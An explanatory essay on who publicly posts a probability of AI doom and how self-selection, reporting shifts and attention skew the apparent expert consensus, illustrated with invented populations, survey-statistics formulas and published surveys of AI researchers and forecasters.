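# Who publicly posts a probability of AI doom, and how that biases the picture of expert opinion

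## What a public p(doom) is, and whose opinion it is meant to show

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Researchers, company executives, philosophers and journalists have given such numbers on social media or in interviews, and readers often take them as a measure of what experts think. In September 2026, when staff at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned about extinction, posts included odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", according to the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Most AI researchers have not posted a number. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in a single year. Public lists of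 p(doom) estimates contain a few dozen names, including some journalists and entrepreneurs.

A credence is the probability that a person privately assigns to a claim. A posted estimate is a p(doom) that a named person has stated in public, on social media or elsewhere. Neither is a measured frequency. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares p(doom) to predicting a sports match, where someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning might bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two sides have never met. It also explains why numbers are useful. Two people may both call themselves optimistic about AI when one means a risk below 1% and the other a risk below 20%.

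### Origin and spread of the term

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement interested in sound reasoning and in risks from AI. Tyler used the term again in 2010 to complain about who supplies the number, arguing that anyone curious about p(doom) should not ask an organisation that raises money by promising to save the world.

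The term reached the wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's best-known scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of AI's dangers. Nicole Levin, who works at an AI startup, wrote in Calcalist that she had heard people at Silicon Valley parties ask for each other's p(doom) as a casual opening line. King (2024) argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that many people had started to use a high p(doom) to signal belonging. King labelled the essay "complete speculation", drawn from a lot of arguing on Twitter, so it is weak evidence of how common the habit is. But if the habit exists, some posted estimates reflect the poster's social circle as well as their beliefs.

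### What counts as doom

"Doom" covers several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction from irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence over their future. If a small population survived, humanity would not be extinct, but either of the other two outcomes could still have occurred. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster.

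The time period varies as well. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of Stability AI, gave 50% for AI systems "wiping us all out" over an "undefined time period", in a statement that the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprints under the title *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Nobody knows which period Mostaque meant, so the two figures can't be ranked. If he meant a century, and the risk per year is constant, his 50% implies a risk of 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 7%, for the first decade, which is lower than Hubinger's figure.

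One person can also hold several numbers at once. Paul Christiano, a co-creator of the method for training chatbots on human feedback, published separate answers to several versions of the question in April 2023, after listeners had misread figures from a podcast:

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| An AI takeover happens | 22% |
| Most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
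| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Any of these could pass for "Christiano's p(doom)", and the largest is four times the smallest.

King's essay describes another ambiguity: a p(doom) can mean the chance of doom outright or the chance of doom *if* somebody builds superintelligence. Two researchers might both estimate a 40% chance of superintelligence this century, a 25% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and no chance of catastrophe otherwise. If one posts 25% and the other multiplies 40% by 25% and posts 10%, readers would wrongly think they disagree.

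People can also post very different numbers while expecting similar outcomes. A commenter under King's essay imagined Alice, who posts 90% and means disempowerment, and Bob, who posts 5% and means that AI kills everyone. Both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither expects AI to kill everyone. Bob considers disempowerment a worthwhile tradeoff and Alice does not, but their percentages don't reflect that disagreement.

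### Whose opinion the numbers are supposed to show

Whether posted estimates give a biased picture of opinion depends on whose opinion one wants to know. The target population is that whole group, including the members who say nothing. A sampling frame is the list of that population from which a researcher draws or invites people, and it rarely matches the population exactly. Grace and colleagues wanted the views of AI researchers, and their frame was everyone who had published at the six venues, which left out engineers at AI companies who never publish. They found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 people in the frame, but 1,607 of those addresses failed. Of the 18,459 people they could reach, 2,778, or 15%, replied.

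Surveys also have selection problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. But Grace and colleagues can at least report how many people they asked and how many did not respond. There is no list of people who might have posted a p(doom) on social media, so nobody can calculate a response rate for those posts.

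"Experts" is a poor description of a target population, because the groups it covers hold different views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, which leans slightly towards agreement. Giving the three groups equal weight would have lowered the average to 2.80, which leans slightly towards disagreement. Whether experts on average call the risks overstated therefore depends on how many of each group the survey includes. The figures are rough, since safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample and most of them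 came from a single fellowship programme, but the gap between their average and the other two is wide.

Older data show a similar split. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked several groups how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans within thirty years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90% among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most cited authors in AI. The question was about capability rather than danger, but people who think superintelligence is unlikely have less reason to post a high p(doom).

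Trained forecasters are another candidate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 170 participants were half subject specialists and half "superforecasters", people with a good record in short-term forecasting contests. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised), cite a superforecaster figure of 0.38%. They also report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 of the 5 points.

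A posted estimate of 20% is four times the median of 5% that machine-learning authors gave to one of Grace and colleagues' questions, and about fifty times the superforecasters' figure. Among safety researchers it might be ordinary, or even low. Some of this spread comes from differences in the wording and date of the questions, and the rest is real disagreement between groups. Because of that disagreement, the same set of posts can overstate one group's worry and understate another's.

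### From a private belief to a public picture

Before a researcher can publish a p(doom), they have to turn a belief about the danger, which may be only a vague unease, into a number. That number is less precise than a percentage suggests. Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. Hinton has given over 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account.

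The researcher then states the number or keeps it private, and some people refuse to give one on principle. Those who do state one may adjust it for the audience, upward to raise an alarm or downward to sound respectable. After that, the researcher has little control over what happens to the number. A post may reach a hundred people or a hundred million, and people who repeat the number often leave out its definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents Wikipedia's list of estimates as probabilities of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, with Christiano at 50%. Christiano himself gave a probability of 11% to the closest event he estimated.

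A little notation makes it easier to see where things can go wrong. Let person *i* in a target population of *N* people have credence *pᵢ*. If that person posts, the number that appears is *pᵢ + dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the reporting shift, the difference between what the person states and what the person believes. Let *wᵢ* be the attention weight, meaning how often readers see this estimate relative to others. Then

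- the average credence in the population is (1/*N*) × Σ *pᵢ*, summing over everyone;
- the average that readers see is Σ *wᵢ*(*pᵢ + dᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*, summing only over those who post.

Apart from chance differences, the public numbers match expert opinion if people with high and low credences are equally likely to post, if the differences between what people post and what they believe average out to zero, and if high and low numbers get equal attention. These errors could also cancel each other out, but there is no general reason to expect that.

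The posting rate is the share of people with a given credence who state it publicly. When it differs between high and low credences, it creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the chance of observing a credence depends on the credence itself. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose nine researchers have a credence of 2% and one has 30%, for a true average of 4.8%. If only the one with 30% posts, readers see 30%. Now suppose all ten post, but the nine say 10% because 2% sounds complacent. Readers then see an average of 12%. Since everyone posted, this error is entirely reporting shift, the difference between the credences people hold and the ones they state. Getting more people to post would fix the first error but not the second.

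The size of selection effects in practice is much less clear. No study seems to have directly measured how a person's chance of posting a p(doom) depends on their credence. The nearest evidence comes from other self-selected groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) polled the audience of a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after. Their median answer before the talk was already in the 40–60% range. The question was adapted from one that Grace and colleagues had asked researchers, whose median answer was 5%.

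The difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to who turned up. Most of the audience were not AI researchers, and they answered more than two years later, choosing from ranges instead of typing a number. Kestin and Soares also told the audience, but not the researchers, to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". They list these differences themselves. Their poll is a good reason not to treat self-selected groups as representative of a profession, but these differences make it hard to calculate a correction from it.

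There is some anecdotal evidence of reporting shift. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter recalled that in 2017 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. Based on private correspondence with researchers, the commenter believed that at least 80% of specialists put the probability above 10%. If so, the published range understated the field's view. However, outsiders cannot check the correspondence, and an organisation's summary of a field is not quite the same as a person adjusting their own number.

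Even a perfect census of AI researchers would establish only what they believe, not whether their estimates are accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom), and nobody has a track record of predicting an event that has never happened. Hinton, whose 10–20% is among the most widely repeated estimates, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

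Even a badly unrepresentative set of posts could be closer to the truth than the profession's median, if the people who post understand the danger better than those who don't. Field's survey gives this some support, because the participants least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so their familiarity may be a result of their concern rather than a sign of better judgement.

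## How uneven posting shifts the average, the median and the spread

In an invented population of 1,000 experts, 450 have a credence of 1%, 350 have 5%, 150 have 20% and 50 have 60%. Their mean credence is 8.2% and their median is 5%. The posting rates below are also invented. Because the population is invented, the reader knows the true average and can see how far the posted figures are from it.

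Suppose that the more worried people are, the more often they post:

| Credence | Experts | Posting rate | Posts | Share of experts | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 2% | 9 | 45% | 17% |
| 5% | 350 | 4% | 14 | 35% | 26% |
| 20% | 150 | 10% | 15 | 15% | 28% |
| 60% | 50 | 30% | 15 | 5% | 28% |

The 53 posts have a mean of 24.1%, almost three times the true mean, and a median of 20%, four times the true median. Every poster was honest, and even in the most worried group, 35 of the 50 people did not post.

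### The selection formula

Let *f*(*x*) be the share of the population with credence *x*, and *s*(*x*) the posting rate at that credence. The share of posts that state *x* is then

*f*(*x*) *s*(*x*) / E[*s*],

where E[*s*] is the average posting rate over the whole population, here 5.3%. For the 60% group this gives 0.05 × 0.30 / 0.053, or 28%. The formula is much older than social media. Pavithradas and Rajesh (2026), in *How to detect a biased sample using the Rényi divergence measure?*, trace it to work by the statisticians R. A. Fisher in 1934 and C. R. Rao in 1965. It applies whenever some values have a better chance of being observed than others.

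The error in the mean follows from it. The mean of the posts is E[*sx*] / E[*s*], and subtracting the true mean E[*x*] leaves

bias = Cov(*s*, *x*) / E[*s*].

Cov(*s*, *x*) is the covariance of posting rate and credence, which is positive when people with higher credences tend to post more. In the example, E[*sx*] is 1.279 percentage points and E[*s*] × E[*x*] is 0.053 × 8.2, or 0.435, so the covariance is 0.844. Dividing it by the mean posting rate, 0.053, gives a bias of 15.9 points, which is the gap between 8.2% and 24.1%. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the same expression for web surveys that anyone can choose to fill in.

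Because the formula divides by E[*s*], the bias depends only on the ratios between posting rates. If every group posted half as often, the expected bias would be the same. Low posting rates alone don't cause bias. If 1% of each group posted, the average of the ten or so posts would be noisy but unbiased. The average in the example is biased because the most worried experts are fifteen times as likely to post as the least worried.

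When the posting rate rises steadily with credence, the mean, the median and every other percentile of the posted values are at least as high as they would be if everyone posted. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions*, a 2021 statistics paper, shows that if the selection function (here, the posting rate) is monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls, then so is the ratio of the observed distribution to the true one. In the example, that ratio climbs from 0.38 at a credence of 1% to 5.7 at 60%, so the posts underrepresent the lowest credences and overrepresent the highest.

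Less worried people could instead be the ones who post more often. If posting rates fell from 30% in the least worried group to 2% in the most worried, 177 people would post, and their estimates would have a mean of 2.8% and a median of 1%.

### Attention works like a second round of selection

Suppose that each post of 1% or 5% gets one unit of attention, each post of 20% gets two and each post of 60% gets ten. The 53 posts then get 203 units in total, of which 150 go to the fifteen posts of 60%. The average estimate that readers see is 47.7%, nearly six times the true mean, although the most worried group is a twentieth of the population.

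Size bias is a closely related statistical effect, which *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) explains with restaurant tables. If one table has two people and another has eight, the average table has five. But if a researcher asks all ten diners how many people are at their table, the average answer is 6.8, because eight of them are at the larger one. Someone scrolling through a feed sees a similarly skewed sample, because a post with a large audience appears in many more feeds. The paper also notes that a telephone survey never reaches households without a telephone line. Silent experts are missed in the same way, so their attention weight is zero however many of them there are.

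### When both ends are loud

People at both extremes may post more often than those in between, since people who think AI doom is absurd may be as keen to say so as people who expect it, and those in the middle have less to argue about. Suppose that the posting rates are 10%, 2%, 4% and 30% for people whose estimates are 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% respectively. Then 45 people post 1%, seven post 5%, six post 20% and fifteen post 60%. The mean of these 73 posts is 15.1%, well above the true mean of 8.2%, but their median is 1%, well below the true median of 5%. Reporting the mean would therefore overstate how worried the experts are, while reporting the median would understate it.

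Even if the mean or the median is accurate, the other may be wrong. If the 60% group posted at a rate of 10% instead of 30%, the mean would be 7.9%, which is nearly correct, but the median would still be 1%.

Product reviews are a real example of this pattern. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes an "underreporting bias" in which customers with moderate experiences are less likely to write a review. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, measured part of the effect with 238,809 reviews from four large online retailers. Reviews that customers wrote on their own initiative averaged 3.88 stars out of five, while those written after the retailer emailed to ask for one averaged 4.3. The unprompted reviews also had a J-shaped distribution, with many top ratings, a smaller cluster at the bottom and few in the middle.

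Customers could ignore the email, so those who responded weren't a random sample. Unprompted reviewers could also see earlier ratings, which may have influenced theirs. A p(doom) is also different from a product rating. But the study shows that the opinions people give when asked can differ from those people volunteer.

Uneven posting also changes how divided experts appear to be. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a value from the mean. The table shows the standard deviation for the invented population under several sets of posting rates.

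| Who posts most | Posting rates at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | Posts | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone posts | 100% in each group | 1,000 | 8.2% | 5% | 13.5 points |
| The most worried | 2%, 4%, 10%, 30% | 53 | 24.1% | 20% | 23.6 points |
| The least worried | 30%, 10%, 4%, 2% | 177 | 2.8% | 1% | 5.7 points |
| Both ends | 10%, 2%, 4%, 30% | 73 | 15.1% | 1% | 23.4 points |
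| The middle | 2%, 10%, 10%, 2% | 60 | 9.1% | 5% | 9.6 points |

In the last row, experts with extreme views post less often, perhaps for fear of looking foolish. The mean is less than a point too high and the median is exactly right, so neither shows that the posts badly undercount very worried experts. Only one of the 60 posts gives a probability of 60%, although one expert in twenty believes it.

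### Meng's error identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the bias formula in a way that separates the quality of a sample from its size. Give each person in the population a 1 if they posted and a 0 if they didn't. Let *ρ* be the correlation between that number and the person's credence, *f* the fraction of the population who posted (not the *f*(*x*) above), and *σ* the standard deviation of credences in the whole population. Then

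mean of posts − true mean = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*.

The formula follows from algebra alone, without any assumption about how people decide to post. The error equals the covariance between posting and credence, divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Posting is recorded as one or zero, so its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing that by *f* gives the middle term.

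Meng calls *ρ* the data defect correlation. In a random sample it differs from zero only by chance. The other two terms measure how much of the population is missing and how much the population's estimates vary. In the first example *f* is 0.053, so the middle term is 4.23, and *σ* is 13.5 points. The error of 15.9 points then implies a correlation of about 0.28.

Many social scientists would call a correlation of 0.28 modest. To find out what it costs, Meng asks how large a random sample would have the same typical error, and calls the answer the effective sample size. It is approximately

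*n*(eff) ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²).

For the 53 posts this comes to 0.72, which is less than one person. Asking one of the 1,000 experts at random and treating the answer as the average would usually be more accurate than averaging all the posts. In 95 cases out of 100, that expert would say 1%, 5% or 20%, and each of those is closer to the experts' average of 8.2% than the posts' average of 24.1% is. A random sample of 53 experts would typically miss by only about 1.8 points.

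Attention increases the error, as a weighted version of Meng's identity shows. With the attention weights above, the correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.48 and the middle term from 4.2 to 6.1. The effective sample size falls to 0.12, whereas an older and better-known measure by the survey statistician Leslie Kish would put it at 26. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for non-random samples, explains that Kish's measure allows for the extra noise from unequal weights but not for the selection bias that remains.

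The example's correlation of 0.28 is deliberately severe and would be enormous for an ordinary survey. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated a biased choice of which AI outputs to grade, with 5% of them graded. A correlation of 0.029 produced a bias like that of a typical online panel whose members sign themselves up. In the invented population, that correlation would raise the mean from 8.2% to only 9.9% with the same number of posts. But the true correlation could be well above 0.029, because people who post a p(doom) have chosen the subject, whereas panel members mostly join before they know what the questions will be. How far above is unknown.

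### Why more posts of the same kind don't help

If every group doubled its posting rate, there would be 106 posts instead of 53, but their mean would still be 24.1%. The effective sample size would also stay at 0.72, because the correlation would rise with the fraction posting. Posting rates could keep rising in proportion until all 50 of the most worried experts had posted, at about 177 posts in total. Any further posts would have to come from the other groups, so the mean would start to fall.

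A larger sample makes the biased result look more certain. Someone who took the 53 posts for a random sample would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 31%. If the population were a hundred times larger, with the same mix of credences and the same posting rates, there would be 5,300 posts and the interval would run from 23.5% to 24.8%. Both intervals miss the true 8.2%. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies Meng's identity to a poll for the 2024 US presidential election and derives that, when the fraction sampled and the correlation stay fixed, the estimate's distance from the truth, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

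Using a large survey from the 2016 US election, Xiao-Li Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting one's voting plans. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of roughly 400.

Vaccination surveys provided a stricter test because official records gave the true figure. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One survey recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, and its effective sample size in April was below 10. Another survey used a panel recruited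 by post from a list of addresses. It had about 1,000 responses per wave and was off by 4.2 points in mid-May.

Self-selected participants are sometimes organised. Bethlehem describes a 2005 Dutch literary prize that the public decided on a website. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that had not been nominated, after Bible societies and Christian media campaigned for it. The vote was within the rules, but it was not a reliable survey of Dutch reading habits.

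Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the Facebook survey, accepted in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination, but argued that Meng's framework applies only to estimating an average at one moment. They built the survey to detect changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do well if its bias stays roughly constant. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did in late March 2021, one of its worst dates.

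By the same reasoning, posted estimates might show whether experts are becoming more worried even if they can't show how worried experts are, but only if posting habits stay the same. In the case where both ends post more often, suppose that nobody changes their mind, but the share of the 60% group who post rises from 10% to 30%, perhaps because a famous colleague has spoken out. The average posted estimate then rises from 7.9% to 15.1%. The error in the vaccination survey also changed over time. Bradley and colleagues point out that it was only a few percentage points in January.

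Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection, that Meng's identity assumes the recorded answers are true, applies directly to p(doom). If each of the 53 posters added five points for effect, the mean would rise to 29.1%. Someone who attributed the whole error to selection would then calculate a correlation of 0.37 instead of 0.28, although the extra error would come from reporting shift.

### Why the posts cannot reveal their own bias

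Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the three categories that came from Rubin's work. Data are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of being missing, as when a weighing scale runs out of batteries. They are missing at random if that chance differs between groups the analyst can identify but is the same within each group. Otherwise, they are missing not at random, which for p(doom) means that whether people stay silent depends on their unobserved belief, even among people with the same recorded characteristics.

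The difference matters because bias in the middle category can be corrected. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 invented experts are safety researchers with an average credence of 28%, and the other 900 average 6%. The overall mean is still 8.2%. If 30% of the safety researchers and 3% of the others post, regardless of what they believe, we would expect 57 posts with a mean of about 17.6%. Anyone who knows the sizes of the two groups can recover the 8.2% by weighting each group's average by its share of the experts (0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × 6). If the more worried members of each group are more likely to post, this reweighting removes only part of the error. Van Buuren's example from opinion research is that people with weaker opinions respond less often, which is close to what the loud-ends case assumes about p(doom).

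Readers can't tell from the posts alone which situation applies. The original 53 posts included nine at 1%, fourteen at 5%, fifteen at 20% and fifteen at 60%. They could have come from the invented population, whose mean is 8.2%. They could also have come from 1,000 experts who all post at the same rate of 5.3%, in which case the true mean is 24.1%. Or they could have come from a more pessimistic profession in which pessimists post less often than optimists. If 50 experts hold 1%, 150 hold 5%, 300 hold 20% and 500 hold 60%, and their posting rates are 18%, 9.3%, 5% and 3%, the same 53 posts appear and the true mean is 36.8%.

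No statistical technique can distinguish between these populations using the posts alone. As Meng puts it, everyone in the sample has responded, so the sample holds no direct information about how responding relates to the answer. Tests for biased samples need outside assumptions. Pavithradas and Rajesh's test, for example, compares the data with a form of bias chosen in advance. They set its thresholds by simulating one family of distributions, but nobody knows which family AI researchers' credences belong to.

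Any estimate of the bias therefore has to draw on knowledge from elsewhere, but people can at least make their guesses explicit. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the survey. About 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% probability on extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Paul Christiano replied that if concerned researchers had been three times as likely to respond, the true share would be about 20% (the exact figure is 18%). He thought a threefold difference was implausibly large, because the invitation had described the survey as being about "progress in AI" and even the largest differences between demographic groups were only about 1.5-fold.

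That argument does not apply to posted estimates. The survey's invitation gave worried researchers little reason to respond more often than others, but people deciding whether to post a p(doom) already know the topic is doom, so worry can affect who posts. In the first invented example, experts who put the probability of doom at 20% or more are about five times as likely to post as the rest, so they write 57% of the posts although they are 20% of the population.

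## Who has a number, who states it and who declines

A person's p(doom) becomes public only if they take an interest in AI, put a number on the danger and choose to state it. How worried they are can affect each step, and the effects multiply.

Suppose that some computing graduates put the probability of AI doom at 20% and others at 1%, and that their careers don't change their minds. In the 20% group, one in five goes into AI research, half of those researchers form a p(doom), and one in ten of those with a number posts it. In the 1% group, each of these rates is half as high. The worried graduates are only twice as likely to take each step, but they are eight times as likely to post a number (1% of them do, against 0.125% of the others). If worried researchers were instead half as likely as their colleagues to post a number they had formed, worried graduates would be only twice as likely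 as the others to post one.

Someone who wants to know what AI researchers think can ignore career choice, because graduates who went into other work aren't in the target population. In the original example, that leaves a ratio of four to one. But someone who wants to know what informed people in general would conclude has to count career choice as part of the selection.

### Who joins the field

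People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, extend this point to AI researchers in general. They argue that a main reason people become AI researchers is that they believe AI can change the world, and that anyone who believes this can reasonably fear that the change will be terrible. Colleagues then reinforce the belief. This is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor offer no measurements of it.

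Selection is also only one explanation for the wide gap that Field found between safety researchers and other AI experts. Safety researchers may have been more worried before they joined, they may have absorbed the worry from colleagues, or they may have learned things that justify it. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these, because all three produce the same gap. And some people start out unconvinced. The speaker in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in California, recalled meeting someone in 2008 who urged a switch to working on AI risk. The speaker wasn't persuaded, promised to think about it, and was giving the audience an update years later. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat.)

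Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection also affects trained forecasters, who may seem like a neutral alternative. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and they suggest that a high p(doom) might make someone more inclined to take up forecasting. If so, forecasters would be more worried than equally skilled people who don't forecast.

The opposite could also happen, since a forecaster who becomes seriously worried about AI may leave general forecasting to work on AI safety. The forecasters who remain would then be less worried as a group. This might explain part of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and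 three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

By a rough calculation, about 42% of the original superforecasters would have had to leave, all from the more worried side, to produce the whole gap. This assumes that superforecasters originally had the same spread of views as the AI experts. Interpolating between the experts' quartiles puts about 29% of them below 0.38%, and for 0.38% to become the median, that 29% would have to make up half of those who remained. Some worried people may have gone straight into safety work without ever becoming forecasters, which would have the same effect. Still, 42% is a large share, and it seems unlikely that departures explain most of the gap. Nobody seems to have counted either the arrivals or the departures.

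In most subjects, results would eventually expose a biased group of forecasters. A few elections, for example, would reveal a consistent bias towards incumbents. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions is a poor substitute. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of ranking higher on the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy based on squared errors. The number is that large partly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, about 80,000 would be enough, still far more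 than a forecasting tournament includes.

### Who forms a number

Many AI researchers who don't state a p(doom) may not have one. Forecasters, rationalists and effective altruists are used to giving probabilities for events that have never happened, but Axios describes this as a "probabilistic dialect" that is foreign to most people. An engineer can find AI alarming, or find the alarm silly, without putting a percentage on the risk. If a survey asks for one, the engineer may enter 5%, but may not have had a number in mind before the question and might give a different one next week.

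The notation in the first section gave every person *i* in the target population a credence *pᵢ*, but some people may not have one, which makes an average credence hard to define. An analyst can leave these people out, or can average the numbers that everyone would give if asked. These are different quantities, and neither is obviously the right meaning of "what experts think".

Forming a considered number also takes time, though a careless one can be given immediately. Michael Nielsen, who wrote *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), set aside a few weeks that year to work out what to think about the subject, but it took him several months of reading, thinking and conversation. Few people would spend months on a danger that struck them as absurd from the start, so the people with considered numbers were probably more worried than average before they began.

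Even calculating a probability can make a person sound more worried. Suppose a researcher considers risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible. The overall probability is their average, about 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four. A colleague with the same uncertainty who never calculated the average might just say that doom is very unlikely, and readers would think the two disagreed. Something similar may happen with higher estimates inside AI companies, where, according to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

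### Why people decline

Some people who have thought about the question still won't give a number. Their reasons matter, because someone who declines may privately have a low estimate, a high one or none at all.

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a former head of AI research at Facebook, rejects the question. According to Axios, he calls any estimate a wild guess but considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) reports his earlier description of the existential threat as "preposterously ridiculous". A list of p(doom) estimates limited to people who give a percentage therefore omits this sceptic.

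Geoffrey Hinton has as low an opinion of such numbers as LeCun does, but he still gives one. Of the two, only Hinton is worried. Two people don't make a pattern, but if one exists, it would be easy to explain. Someone trying to warn the public can use even a bad number, while someone who thinks the warning is ridiculous may feel that any number gives it too much credit.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the numbers on more general grounds. They say that a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

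- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. No comparable record exists for extinction by AI.
- **A reliable theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody has a theory of that kind for technological progress and politics.
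- **Personal judgement.** A good track record can make someone's judgement worth trusting, but no track record covers anything like human extinction.

They conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates, especially policies that impose heavy and uneven burdens, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly. They do not object to academic forecasting or to companies using forecasts privately.

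One reply is that a government that refuses to use a number still has to judge the risk, because doing nothing means acting as if the risk were small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that officials can weigh evidence and arguments without claiming a precision that nobody has. Their argument against the numbers applies equally to 0.01% and 90%, so you can't tell how worried someone is from the fact that they accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor think published estimates may be systematically too high, so it would be strange to count them as secret pessimists, but someone else could accept their whole case about the numbers and still be terrified.

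Others decline to give a number because they don't know. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune that the chance of AI causing extinction is "not zero" and that anything more would be guessing, as Royle reports in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026). Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement that compared the importance of preventing extinction from AI with that of preventing nuclear war, and she said it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk, so "not zero" may not mean "tiny". It is compatible with 0.1%, with 40%, and with having no particular number in mind.

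Employers can also discourage people from answering. Large companies often require staff to get permission before they speak to journalists or appear on podcasts, and an employee whose remarks lead to an alarming headline may not get permission again. This probably hides more high estimates than low ones, because a company that sells AI has little reason to object when a researcher calls extinction far-fetched. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon was trying to raise the alarm, and softening one's words isn't quite the same as refusing to give a number, but Coxon had worked with some of these people.

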